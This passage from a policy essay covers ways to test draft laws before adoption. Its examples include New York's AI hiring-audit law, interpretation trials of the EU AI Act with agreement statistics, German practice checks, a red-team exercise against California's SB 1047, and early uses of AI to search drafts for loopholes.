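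Daily fines can turn a $375 penalty into about $137,000 over a year, but to collect them the city has to prove how long the employer used the tool. Employers are supposed to publish the date they started using it, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits they studied, and an employer that publishes no audit is unlikely to publish the date.

If the helpline passed every complaint to the department, the chance of a fine would rise to 5%, and the expected fine at the lowest daily rate would be $6,844. Quadrupling the rate without changing the helpline would produce the same expected fine. Doing both would raise it to $27,375, finally making the audit the cheaper choice.

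These results depend heavily on the invented figures. If an audit cost only $5,000, the top daily rate would be enough to make it worthwhile. The last column of the table is more useful to a drafter because it doesn't require a guess about how many people will complain. For the middle row, the drafter only has to judge whether the city could catch and fine about one silent employer in seven each year. It probably couldn't if the department has no plan to look for such employers.

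The calculation leaves out the risk of publishing a bad result. A 2% chance that the audit would lead to a $1 million settlement would double the expected cost of obeying by adding $20,000. The calculation also leaves out legal fees, embarrassment and the many employers that obey laws without weighing the costs.

An overzealous enforcer could reach a very different total under the same law. Failing to give a candidate the required notice is a separate violation, and the city might count one for every applicant. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, had 368,536 applications in its 2022 fiscal year, according to its comment on New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. At $375 per violation, a year without notices could cost it up to $138 million, less the share for applicants living outside the city. *Null Compliance* describes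 the unit of violation as unclear. Like the Illinois fingerprint law, this one needed to define a single violation.

### Which factors could the drafters have scored?

Much of this was visible before July 2023. The table below applies the eleven factors to an employer that uses a covered tool without publishing an audit.

| Factor | Evidence available before the law took effect | Evidence that came later |
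|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The scope test was public but hard to apply | Some employers implied that not relying "solely" on a tool was enough to escape the law |
| Costs and benefits | Audits cost money, and bad results could help people sue | Auditors said some clients paid for audits and withheld them |
| Acceptance | Public comments were mixed | Of 26 employers that replied to researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them |
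| Respect for authority | Hard to score | Still hard to score |
| Non-government control | Employers paid their own auditors, and applicants couldn't see how a tool was used | Trained students struggled to find audits |
| Reporting | Applicants who received no notice wouldn't know there was anything to report | 75% of test calls went astray |
| Inspection | The city planned no central register of audits | The department relied mainly on complaints |
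| Detection | Only the employer knew how much weight it gave a score | The city found one problem where the state found at least 17 potential ones |
| Selectivity | Without a register, the city had no easy way to pick out silent employers | The city checked only companies that had published audits |
| Sanction | There was no enforcement record yet | Enforcement actions were rare |
| Severity | The first fine was $375, and the unit of violation was unclear | The unit of violation is still unclear |

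The reporting factor should have worried the drafters most. The law depended on complaints from applicants, but an employer that broke it by sending no notice also kept applicants from learning they had grounds to complain. Drafters could have seen this problem, the hidden weights, and the small first fine from the text alone.

Public comments offered more clues. One commenter warned in January 2023 that auditors might favour large clients because the auditors had their own economic interests. NYU Langone complained that waiting ten business days before using a tool would slow the hiring of nurses, which suggested low acceptance of the requirement. The final rules let an employer give notice on its website, so a standing notice should avoid most of that delay. A drafter should check whether an objection is based on a real burden or a misunderstanding, though either could lead an employer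 to disobey.

A drafter could have guessed that employers would hide bad audits, but not how many would do so or that the students would find 18 reports. It is also easy to find weaknesses in a law already known to have performed badly, so scoring it now is a weak test of how well the table predicts. A fairer test would be to have people score several new laws before they take effect, then compare the scores with what happens.

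An inexpensive rehearsal before July 2023 could have revealed some facts that emerged only later. The city could have placed a few dozen test calls to its helpline. It could also have given its reviewers ten sample audits with deliberate mistakes and counted how many of the mistakes they found.

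## Trying the draft on real cases before adoption

Test calls and sample audits would have shown New York how well it could enforce its law. A trial application shows how well a draft's wording works by having people apply it to real cases. They might have to decide, for example, whether a translation of a hospital's discharge instructions counts as "medical advice". People in an ordinary consultation say what they think of a draft, but they rarely have to make such decisions.

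### How to run a trial

The drafters first choose cases, and a few dozen are enough for a first attempt. Most should be real products, because drafters tend to invent cases that suit their text. Some should be obvious, to check that readers understand the task, and many should be borderline. Pairs that differ in a single fact are especially useful. For example, the drafters of the chatbot clause could describe the same symptom checker with and without the label "general wellness information". Before anyone else sees the cases, the drafters write down how they want the rule to treat each one.

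The readers should include people who would enforce the rule and people who would have to obey it. It helps to have engineers as well as lawyers, and someone who can speak for the people the rule protects. Several AI models can serve as extra readers, since differences in their interpretations may point to unclear wording, but they can't replace the officials and companies who will use the text.

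Each reader works alone, with only the text and guidance they would have in practice. For every case, they write down their answer, the words they based it on and any facts they had to assume. They should be allowed to answer "can't tell" so that they don't have to guess.

The drafters then compare the readers' answers with one another and with their own. If the readers disagree, the wording is probably unclear. If they agree with one another but not with the drafters, the wording is clear but wrong. It has a loophole if every reader leaves out a system the drafters wanted to cover, and it overreaches if every reader includes one the drafters wanted to exclude. Consultation responses would not describe such wording as confusing, because it seems clear to everyone who reads it.

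Finally, the drafters use the reasons readers gave to trace each disagreement to a phrase. They rewrite the phrase and test it on new readers, because the first readers have learned what the drafters meant.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two readers classify 100 AI systems as high-risk or low-risk:

| | Reader B: high-risk | Reader B: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: high-risk** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
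| **Reader A: low-risk** | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 76 systems, so their raw agreement is 76%, but they would have agreed on 58% by chance. Each reader calls 30% of the systems high-risk. If they had assigned that label at random at the same rate, both would have said "high-risk" for 30% × 30% = 9% of the systems and "low-risk" for 70% × 70% = 49%, which adds up to 58%.

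*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this luck. It divides the agreement that the readers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (76% − 58%) / (100% − 58%) = 18/42 ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the readers did no better than chance. Here both readers rated 30% of systems high-risk, but they agreed on only 18 of the 42 systems that at least one of them rated high-risk. A drafter who compared only their totals would miss this disagreement.

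Kappa is a rough measure in a small trial. With 100 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.23 to 0.63, so a rise to 0.50 after a rewrite could easily be due to chance. Kappa also equals 1 when all the readers misunderstand a rule in the same way. A drafter will usually learn more from reading the reasons behind the 24 split cases than from the score.

Related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, work with more than two readers. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three classes and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about whether a requirement concerned a risk specific to AI.

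### A small trial of the draft AI Act

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, in *Tough Decisions?*, report a trial at Delft University of Technology that followed much of this procedure. They asked 16 people, seven of them with a legal background, to sort AI systems into the four risk classes of the draft Act: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. Four of the eight cases came from the draft, and researchers had described the other four as difficult. Each person classified four cases using only the text and four with the help of a decision tree, a chart of questions leading to an answer.

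Using only the text, the readers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 on the obvious cases and 0.23 on the difficult ones. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. The readers got only about two thirds of the obvious cases right. The lawyers agreed with one another more than the other readers did, but their alpha on the obvious cases was only 0.51.

The decision tree raised agreement on the obvious cases to 0.44 but lowered it on the difficult ones to 0.09. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, a gain of only two correct answers out of 32.

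*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), the longer paper on the trial, traces the disagreements. One case was a system that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some readers thought this distorted human behaviour and was therefore prohibited, while others considered it a high-risk workplace tool. In another case, about software that predicts reoffending, readers disagreed about whether past offenders were a "vulnerable group".

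Some of the confusion may have come from the decision tree rather than the law. Its first question was whether a system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", and one reader wanted to know when harm becomes significant. Drafters who give readers a flow chart with the text are testing the flow chart too. The choice of readers also matters, since several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

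### Which phrases made systems hard to classify?

A larger study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), came out in March 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law. It classified 106 systems from a public library of examples under the Commission's 2021 draft, while also considering later proposals from Parliament and the Council. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, had developed the method with partner companies.

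| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

Between 18% and 58% of the systems could have been high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

Four parts of the draft accounted for 35 of the 42 unclear cases. Law enforcement accounted for the most, with 13. The draft covered some systems used by the police "or on their behalf", and banks must by law look out for money laundering, so it was unclear whether a bank's software for spotting suspicious payments was used on behalf of the police. appliedAI seems to have been unsure too, since it called one bank's money-laundering detector high-risk and put a similar fraud detector in the unclear group.

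Under a heading about employment and managing workers, the draft covered systems that "allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits". appliedAI could not rule out that this included a food company's recipe chatbot, because it learns customers' preferences and then tells them how to peel a pineapple. The heading makes this reading strained, but drafters looking for overreach need to find strained readings, and adding "to workers" after "tasks" would have ruled this one out.

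The phrase "safety component" caused similar trouble. A chemical company used AI to warn its truck drivers about dangerous stretches of road, and a failure could have contributed to an accident. appliedAI couldn't tell whether that made the software a safety component in the management of road traffic.

The 40% figure needs some caution. appliedAI exists to speed up the use of AI, its partner companies would face higher costs under a broad high-risk category, and Bavaria's digital minister called some of the results "alarming" in the foreword. The study gives one classification for each system and doesn't report how well readers agreed. In at least one case description, it also mixes together a financial firm's voice recognition and an online shop's search engine, then classifies the result as high-risk because it identifies people by voice.

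appliedAI's most useful finding may be a disagreement between companies and the EU institutions over unclear cases. It expected companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk to be safe, but in its discussions with the institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed potentially low-risk. If companies did act this way and the cases were low-risk, many companies would have complied with rules that lawmakers never meant for them. appliedAI urged the institutions to classify the unclear cases themselves and see whether their own people agreed.

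### Asking readers whether a rule is clear

Meta, which develops AI models, supports Open Loop, a programme that tries out proposed technology rules on companies. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gomes de Andrade and Zarra, 2022) describes the programme's first exercise on the draft AI Act. Meta designed and ran the exercise with Estonian ministries and Malta's digital innovation authority. For three weeks in June and July 2022, 53 participants answered questions and completed tasks on an online platform. The report calls them AI companies, although the list includes a law firm and a university.

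Most participants found the provisions clear and feasible, but they reported problems when they considered their own work. They understood the definitions of "provider" and "user" but said that the two roles overlap when companies build and adjust a system together. Many were also unsure how to describe their systems in the technical documentation that the draft required. Asking participants whether a draft is clear will probably produce more favorable results than asking them to complete the documentation it requires.

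Participants called it unrealistic to require training data to be "free of errors" and "complete". They preferred a European Parliament amendment that required this only to the best extent possible. Meta had an obvious interest in a lighter duty, but the objection is sound, since hardly any large dataset is free of errors. Not all of the report's recommendations simply favour industry. It also recommended that regulators hire enough qualified staff to check the documentation, so that it doesn't become a "paper tiger".

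Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner studied how people in industry apply the final Act in *Self-Service or Not?* (2025). They built a web tool that takes users through the Act's risk categories, and 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used it, mostly to classify AI systems from their own work. The researchers watched 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone. All three researchers are affiliated with Siemens, which has an interest in rules that its engineers can apply without a lawyer.

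Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 said that particular questions were difficult. Nine named the question of whether any of 20 other EU laws required an outside body to assess their product. The term "safety component" again caused problems, partly because the AI Act and the EU's law on machinery define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition may confidently apply it, get the wrong answer, and report no difficulty, so a trial should compare people's answers as well as ask how they felt about them.

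The observers also saw participants misread the list of prohibited practices. Several classified their systems wrongly because they thought about how somebody might misuse them, when the question was about their intended purpose. Participants opened definitions and worked examples more often than other kinds of help, while links to the text of the law helped least. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples. That would help honest readers, but some of the British companies McBarnet studied treated worked examples as new rules to get around.

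### How many systems does a rule cover?

A trial can also show whether a rule covers far more or fewer cases than its drafters expect. In its 2026 study *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a related organisation, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, tried this on a larger scale after the Act's adoption. A language model classified 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups from their websites and product materials, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute could not classify 69 start-ups because the descriptions left out details or the answer depended on how a customer used the product. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, and 48.3% were low-risk.

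The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% does not hold for German start-ups, but its headline figure alone does not show this, because the two measured different things. The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that are high-risk, whereas the institute counted start-ups and classed each by its riskiest use. The start-ups had about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of start-ups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. A start-up's uses probably resemble one another, so the true share of high-risk uses is likely to be above 7%.

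Bavaria's digital ministry funded the study as part of a programme that helps companies comply. The study's recommendations include delaying the high-risk and transparency duties, and a high count of affected companies supports that request. Drafters who use such a count should decide beforehand whether to count products, uses or companies.

### What changed in the final Act

It is hard to show that any of these trials changed the law. The final Act requires only that training data be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", as the Open Loop participants wanted. But Parliament had proposed that wording before the participants saw it, so they supported the change rather than caused it.

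appliedAI's study has a similar example. Under the Commission's draft, it classified an energy organisation's system for detecting cyberattacks as high-risk, because the system protected critical infrastructure. The Council's draft of November 2022 had already said that components used only for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, and the final Act says so too.

Other phrases survived, including "allocate tasks" and "on behalf of". Lawmakers may have considered the recipe chatbot too far-fetched to worry about, and they left many hard cases to later guidance. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission was due to publish that guidance on 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May. By then, companies had faced some of appliedAI's questions for more than three years.

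### Germany's practice checks and simulation games

Germany has made trials with practitioners a regular part of government. In a *practice check*, a ministry brings together people who must follow a set of rules and officials who enforce them, usually for a workshop led by a moderator. The participants go through a real task, such as getting permission for a wind turbine, and point out where the rules get in the way. Trade associations help find participants, but they and the ministry's own experts mostly observe.

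The consultancy Prognos reviewed these checks for the National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that advises the government on better lawmaking. Prognos' 2026 report, *Wirksam und praxisnah regieren durch Evaluierung und Praxischecks*, counts 40 checks by 15 ministries between summer 2023 and March 2025. Prognos examined eight exercises closely. Only two concerned planned changes to the law, while the other six looked for needless bureaucracy in existing rules.

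One of the two was a *simulation game*, in which real authorities apply a draft to specific cases as if it were law. Six municipalities, from the cities of Hannover and Leipzig to the small town of Hemsbach, did this with planned amendments to the federal building code. A simulation game is closer to the trial described above than a workshop is, because it produces decisions that the drafters can compare. The weakness of the building code game was that only public authorities took part, and a property developer might have read the amendments quite differently.

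Prognos found that practice checks were quick and kept discussion on practical details instead of party politics. But the ministries had no common method, and their small, selective groups did not represent everyone affected. Ministries generally followed up on recommendations they could carry out themselves, but were less committed to those that needed another ministry's help.

When a check covers a draft law, nobody has experience of the rule yet, so participants have to answer from assumptions. Their opinion of the planned rule can also influence what they say about how it would work. Prognos recommends that drafters explain the planned rule in more depth and check more carefully whether the answers are plausible. But once readers have been told what a clause is supposed to mean, they can no longer show how someone without that explanation would read it. It would be safer to collect their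 separate answers first and explain afterwards.

The government now wants to hold more checks early in drafting. Since early 2026, its digital ministry has been building a Centre for Better Regulation to bring together practice checks and similar methods. DigitalService's *How we work at the Centre for Better Regulation*, by two people involved in the project, says that officials hesitate to consult others early because they fear bad publicity. Ministries could get around this by testing two or three versions of a single clause without revealing which one they prefer.

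### Why volunteers miss evasion

People who volunteer for a trial usually want to understand the rule. Most Open Loop participants said they would assess the risks of their systems even if the law did not require it. Volunteers like these are good at finding wording that confuses an honest reader, and they will often complain about overreach because it would cost them money. But they are much less likely to reveal a loophole. A company that plans to claim an exemption from the high-risk rules by calling its CV-ranking software a "preparatory" tool gains nothing by telling the drafters.

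None of these trials was designed to have participants look for ways around the rule, so low disagreement is weak evidence that a draft has no loopholes. For example, a company could avoid a rule that applies only to chatbots with at least 100,000 users by running three chatbots with 90,000 users each. Readers would all agree that the rule doesn't cover any of the three, even if they knew that the same company ran them.

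Drafters can give some readers in a trial a motive to look for loopholes. Research for the Commission, quoted by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, put the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one product. The drafters could ask half of the readers to imagine running such a company and having to pay this if its product is high-risk, and tell the other half nothing about costs. If many more readers in the first group decide that ranking CVs is only "preparatory", the word is too easy to interpret in a company's favour.

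Even these readers can only argue about the product they are given, while a real company could also redesign it or move part of the work to a subsidiary.

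## Assigning people to attack the draft: the case of California's SB 1047

Members of a red team invent their own cases, whereas people in a trial application judge the cases they are given. Each red team member has a goal, such as winning a prosecution the drafters would think absurd or keeping a dangerous product outside the rule.

Neil Chilson tried attacking the draft of SB 1047 in August 2024, shortly before the final votes. Chilson is a lawyer and former senior employee of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. In *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024), he argues that people who attack AI models to find their weaknesses should do the same to AI bills. A legislature may take years to amend a statute, much longer than a company usually needs to fix a model.

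### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model, provided the training also took more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training began, they had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with any secrets removed, and be able to shut the model down. They also had to take "reasonable care" to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), lists four kinds of critical harm:

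- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

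Earlier versions of the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, charged fees to developers, made some false statements punishable as perjury, and covered cheaper models with "similar performance". Amendments removed all of these provisions, limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. Chilson welcomed the changes and pointed out that supporters had dismissed many of the concerns behind them as fanciful. Another critic, Dean Ball, was less satisfied and complained in *SB 1047 is Amended* (Ball, 2024) that the division still existed "in all but name" because other state bodies had taken over its work.

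### Roles, scenarios and a judge

Each member of a red team needs a role and a motive. These six would suit SB 1047:

| Role | What this person wants | Where to start in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious prosecutor | A famous case that ends in a win | Harms of "comparable severity" |
| Hostile regulator | To slow AI development without a new law | Guidance on unreasonable risk, and rules for audits |
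| Rival company | To delay a competitor's launch | Courts may consider whether a developer's protocol is "inferior" to others |
| Disgruntled employee | Revenge, or protection from dismissal | The whistleblower clause protects some reports even if the employer broke no law |
| Compliant auditor | To keep the client | Fines for related violations total at most $10 million |
| Evasive developer | To train a powerful model without the duties | A model must exceed both a computing threshold and a cost threshold |

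The organiser gives each person a scenario and the exact text of the draft, because a summary leaves out the words an attacker would use and obscures simple mistakes. For example, SB 1047 would have let the state fine an auditor for violating a paragraph that places duties only on developers. The drafters probably meant the next paragraph, which forbids auditors from misrepresenting their findings. The mistake would have done little damage, since another part of the clause covers deliberate violations.

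Attackers then write down every step from a clause to the result they want, including any facts they need to prove. A judge who did not work on the draft, preferably someone who has argued such cases in court, rates how plausible each step is. The judge should also assess whether the threat of a case would change a company's behaviour even if the case would fail.

Chilson worked through two roles, the prosecutor and the hostile regulator. He mentioned the rival, the employee and the auditor but did not develop them, and he did not include a developer trying to evade the bill. His exercise therefore tested the bill for overreach but barely for loopholes.

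### The prosecutor and the $400 million outage

In Chilson's first scenario, set in 2030, a security company called MobHit sends out a faulty update that stops millions of computers in California from starting. Airlines and an electricity company lose service, and the damage comes to $400 million. A woman suffers severe kidney damage because her home dialysis machine fails. MobHit had used a small contractor's tool to check the update, and the tool relied partly on Clod, a large model made by Anthropomorphic.

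The prosecutor targets Anthropomorphic because it is famous and rich. The damage is $400 million, below the $500 million threshold, so he argues that it is "of comparable severity". He says Clod materially contributed to the outage by missing the error, and he treats the size of the disaster as evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care.

The first step is harder under the final text than Chilson suggests. The $500 million threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026, reaching about $580 million by 2030 at 3% a year, so the outage would have caused only 69% of the required damage. More importantly, the threshold applies to cyberattacks and to conduct resembling a serious crime, and an accidental outage is probably neither. The prosecutor would therefore need the catch-all even if the damage were $2 billion. Anthropomorphic could argue that "other grave harms" means different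 kinds of disaster, and that the $500 million threshold would be pointless if smaller losses counted too. The prosecutor could cite the bill's instruction that courts construe it "liberally" in favour of its purposes.

The second step is also open to dispute. The bill excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause the harm. Anthropomorphic would say that the update was faulty before it reached Clod, while the prosecutor would say that MobHit released it only because the check found nothing.

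Chilson missed an easier argument for his prosecutor because he assumed that Anthropomorphic had followed its procedures. The bill required developers to implement their protocols as written, and it allowed fines for any violation that caused bodily harm or property damage, with no $500 million minimum. If Anthropomorphic had skipped a test it had promised in its protocol, and the prosecutor could prove that this caused the outage, he could seek a fine without calling the outage a critical harm. The fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train Clod.

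The bill's supporters had a good reply on reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, explains in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, which weighs the cost of precautions against the risk and doesn't require anyone to prove that a product is perfectly safe. A developer would be liable only if its failure to take care had caused or materially enabled the harm, and victims could already sue it for that under existing law. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The size of the disaster was not on the list, though the bill called the listed factors "relevant but not conclusive".

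Nathan Calvin, who represented one of the bill's sponsors, had a more mixed view. In the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047", he called the vagueness of reasonable care "both a bug and a feature" and accepted that it was unclear what reasonable care meant for frontier developers.

### The regulator who wants to stop AI

In Chilson's second scenario, officials who want to halt AI development look for ways to do it under the bill, even without a disaster. An earlier version of the bill required developers to certify to the Frontier Model Division, before training, that a model would be safe. An official could have claimed that developers had to wait for the division to accept the certificate before they started training.

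The final version only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their protocol. Chilson concedes that this word makes it harder for an agency to claim the power to approve protocols, but thinks an aggressive agency could still persuade the few companies involved to wait for its approval. He has in mind the Government Operations Agency, which took over some of the division's work, but the final text required developers to send the copy to the attorney general.

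The attorney general would have been in a better position to cause delay. The copy had to arrive before training began, and the attorney general could demand the full version, ask questions about it, and seek an injunction without waiting for harm. Mowshowitz considers an injunction a high bar because a judge would have to grant it. But in an August letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) called this power "still a vector for overreach", although it had concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

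Chilson lists several other things a hostile agency could do. The strongest is to put the discarded requirements into the binding audit rules, and Anthropic also found the audit provisions ambiguous. He also suggests that the agency could issue guidance against releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. A nine-member board, including someone from the open-source community, would have had to approve the guidance, and developers would only have had to "consider" it. But Calvin expected such guidance to influence what counted as reasonable care, so a company might not feel free to ignore it.

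His weakest claim is that the state could redefine which models the bill covered "without clear limits". The agency could change the computing thresholds, but the $100 million minimum would stay, adjusted only for inflation.

### Adding an evasive developer

The missing role is easy to add. Suppose a developer wants to spend $190 million on training a model without coming under the bill. Its written argument might run as follows:

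1. The bill covers a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million.
2. The developer spends $95 million on training, so the model is not covered.
3. It then spends another $95 million on training the same model further.
4. The bill has a separate test for *fine-tuning*, or further training, but defines this as adjusting a model that is already covered. This model was not.
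5. The developer treats the two stages as separate training runs, neither of which cost more than $100 million, and concludes that the finished model is not covered.

A judge should probably rate the last step as weak, because the ordinary meaning of "trained using" includes all the computing power that went into the model. Mowshowitz considers a similar trick, in which several companies coordinate their fine-tuning to stay below a threshold, and expects a court to ask "who are you kidding". But the drafters could have removed the argument by adding up the computing power used in successive stages, as SB 53 does.

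The drafters had anticipated other forms of evasion. The bill treated a group "acting in concert" as one person and required courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had designed to avoid liability. A developer could not have escaped simply by dividing its work among subsidiaries.

Supporters can be good at this role too. Mowshowitz noticed that a protocol stating that a company laughs at safety would meet the bill's definition of a "safety and security protocol". He then found that it would fail the detailed requirements in the next section. A red team should likewise check any flaw it finds in a definition against the rest of the bill, because later provisions often fix it.

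### Can a weak reading win through a settlement?

Mowshowitz's replies are mostly about what a court would decide. Chilson answers that many cases never reach a court decision. He says an enforcer wants successful cases against big companies, and a settlement counts as a success. According to Chilson, the FTC settles the overwhelming majority of its unfair or deceptive practices cases, and a company that settles usually accepts conditions on its behaviour for 20 years.

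In the outage example, suppose the judge of the exercise gives the prosecutor a 30% chance of persuading a court that the outage was a critical harm. If he succeeds, he has a 50% chance of showing that Clod materially contributed, and if he succeeds again, a 30% chance of proving a lack of reasonable care. His chance of winning on all three points is 30% × 50% × 30%, or 4.5%. If the claim is for $400 million, the company's expected loss is $18 million. If fighting the case would cost another $20 million, settling for anything below $38 million would save the company money on average.

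These figures are invented, and a developer could have other reasons to fight a claim. SB 1047 would have covered only a few developers, all able to afford good lawyers. A developer that expected to face the same attorney general for years might fight the first weak claim to discourage others.

Chilson's evidence also falls short of his claim. Companies settle strong cases as well as weak ones, so a high settlement rate does not show that bad readings succeed. His main example is Facebook's $5 billion settlement after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 50 million profiles. He sees no evidence that any user was injured, and believes the FTC would probably not have brought a case without the public furor. But Facebook was already under an FTC order, and the agency could plausibly accuse it of failing to follow procedures such as vetting outsiders who received data.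 The case supports his warning that officials will search a company's paperwork for mistakes after a scandal, but it does not show that they won with a far-fetched reading. To show that, he would need cases in which companies settled and a court later rejected the same legal theory.

### The veto and the next bill

Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His message did not mention "comparable severity" or "transmit". He objected to selecting models by their cost and size. In effect, he argued that this threshold created both a loophole, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and overreach, because the bill would impose strict standards on even the "most basic functions" of a large model.

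SB 53, which became law a year later, dropped the catch-all. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only three listed kinds of incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the state prescribes no particular standard for large developers' safety frameworks. These developers must still "transmit" summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but this duty gives the state no power to approve those models.

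Chilson may not have influenced these changes. In July 2024, about a month before his exercise, Anthropic (2024) had already asked legislators to remove the "vague catch-all critical harm provision".

### When the red team opposes the bill

Chilson's exercise can easily be criticized as lobbying. He had opposed SB 1047 from the start and called the beliefs behind it "deeply misguided". He ended by predicting that the bill would cost tens of millions of dollars and delay new models by three to six months, though neither scenario had tested either prediction.

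Lobbying of this kind can mislead people about a bill. Mowshowitz accuses some of the bill's industry opponents of knowingly spreading false claims about it. He mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold. A red team will add to this confusion if it publishes every alarming reading unchecked.

But an attacker's reading can be right whatever their motives. Anthropic, which ended up cautiously favourable to the bill, disliked the same catch-all. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast and wanted the governor to sign, credited Ball and other critics with improving the text. Opponents have the strongest reason to look for faults, so drafters who ignore them will miss some.

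It would be better to recruit attackers from both sides. In a commentary on an earlier draft, the Institute for Law & AI raised almost the opposite worry to Chilson's. It argued that developers should face consequences for a catastrophe even if the attorney general could not prove that their safety plans were inadequate. Someone with that concern would be well suited to play a developer trying to evade the law. It may also help to swap roles, so that a supporter of the bill has to plan the strongest abusive prosecution and an opponent has to find a way for a developer to escape liability.

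The judge should see the arguments without their authors' names. The organisers can then publish every argument, including the attacks that failed, with its rating and the drafters' reply, so that outsiders can check whether the team has been fair. They should hold back a serious loophole until the drafters have had a chance to fix it, because publishing it sooner would help people evade the rules.

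### A permanent red team

Chilson announced that he was starting a red-teaming programme for AI legislation. In the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, David Bray proposes that the US government have a permanent red team of people and AI systems. The team would examine every US technology policy before the government issues it, looking for ways that hostile states and other adversaries could exploit it. The National Security Council, which advises the president, would consider the team's findings.

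A permanent team could learn from one draft to the next and would not depend on opponents having the time and money to study a bill. But Bray's examples show that it would need a clear task. In one, Iran used front companies and intermediaries in other countries to evade export controls, and better wording might make that harder. In others, Russia sold rocket engines to buyers who disliked American restrictions, and China limited exports of gallium and germanium in response to US chip controls. Neither country needed a loophole. A team might have predicted their responses, but the useful advice would have been about whether to adopt the policy or how to prepare for retaliation.

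Bray is also concerned almost entirely with foreign adversaries. A team with that focus could approve a rule that no smuggler can evade and never consider how an ambitious American prosecutor might use it. A team that had to review every technology policy might also get too many drafts and start approving them routinely. It could instead concentrate on drafts with large penalties, broad discretionary powers or valuable exemptions, where both kinds of attacker have the most to gain.

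## Using AI to search a draft for loopholes and overreach

An AI model can write hundreds of attacks on a draft in an afternoon, while a human red team has time for only a handful of scenarios. Someone still has to check which of the model's attacks would work. Researchers have tried three approaches: asking a model to find the faults, simulating people who profit under the rule, and translating the rule into code that a program can search. They have mostly tested these approaches on tax law and other existing rules, and have looked for loopholes far more often than for overreach.

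### Asking a model directly

A drafting error in Estonia let online casinos avoid about €2 million in tax, according to Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation*. *From Slip-Up to Solution* recounts how the bill got past ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office. A member of the public named Ilves tried AI tools on the bill and concluded that the people involved had either not used them or used the wrong prompts. He then built a checker for other bills, which he could do because Estonia's parliament publishes its drafts as open data.

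Legislative staff had some success with the same method in a pilot described in George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026), where AI helped them identify gaps and foresee problems in carrying out a law. The panel behind the pilot advised asking a model only questions it has enough information to answer.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, set a harder test. In software, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to fix it. A legal zero-day must meet five criteria:

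- it is a new discovery about how one or more laws work;
- it takes effect at once, without a court case;
- it comes from outside the legal system, not from a new statute or government order;
- it seriously disrupts government or society;
- it takes weeks or months to put right.

Their main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, several sitting members turned out to be disqualified because other countries' laws made them citizens there. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

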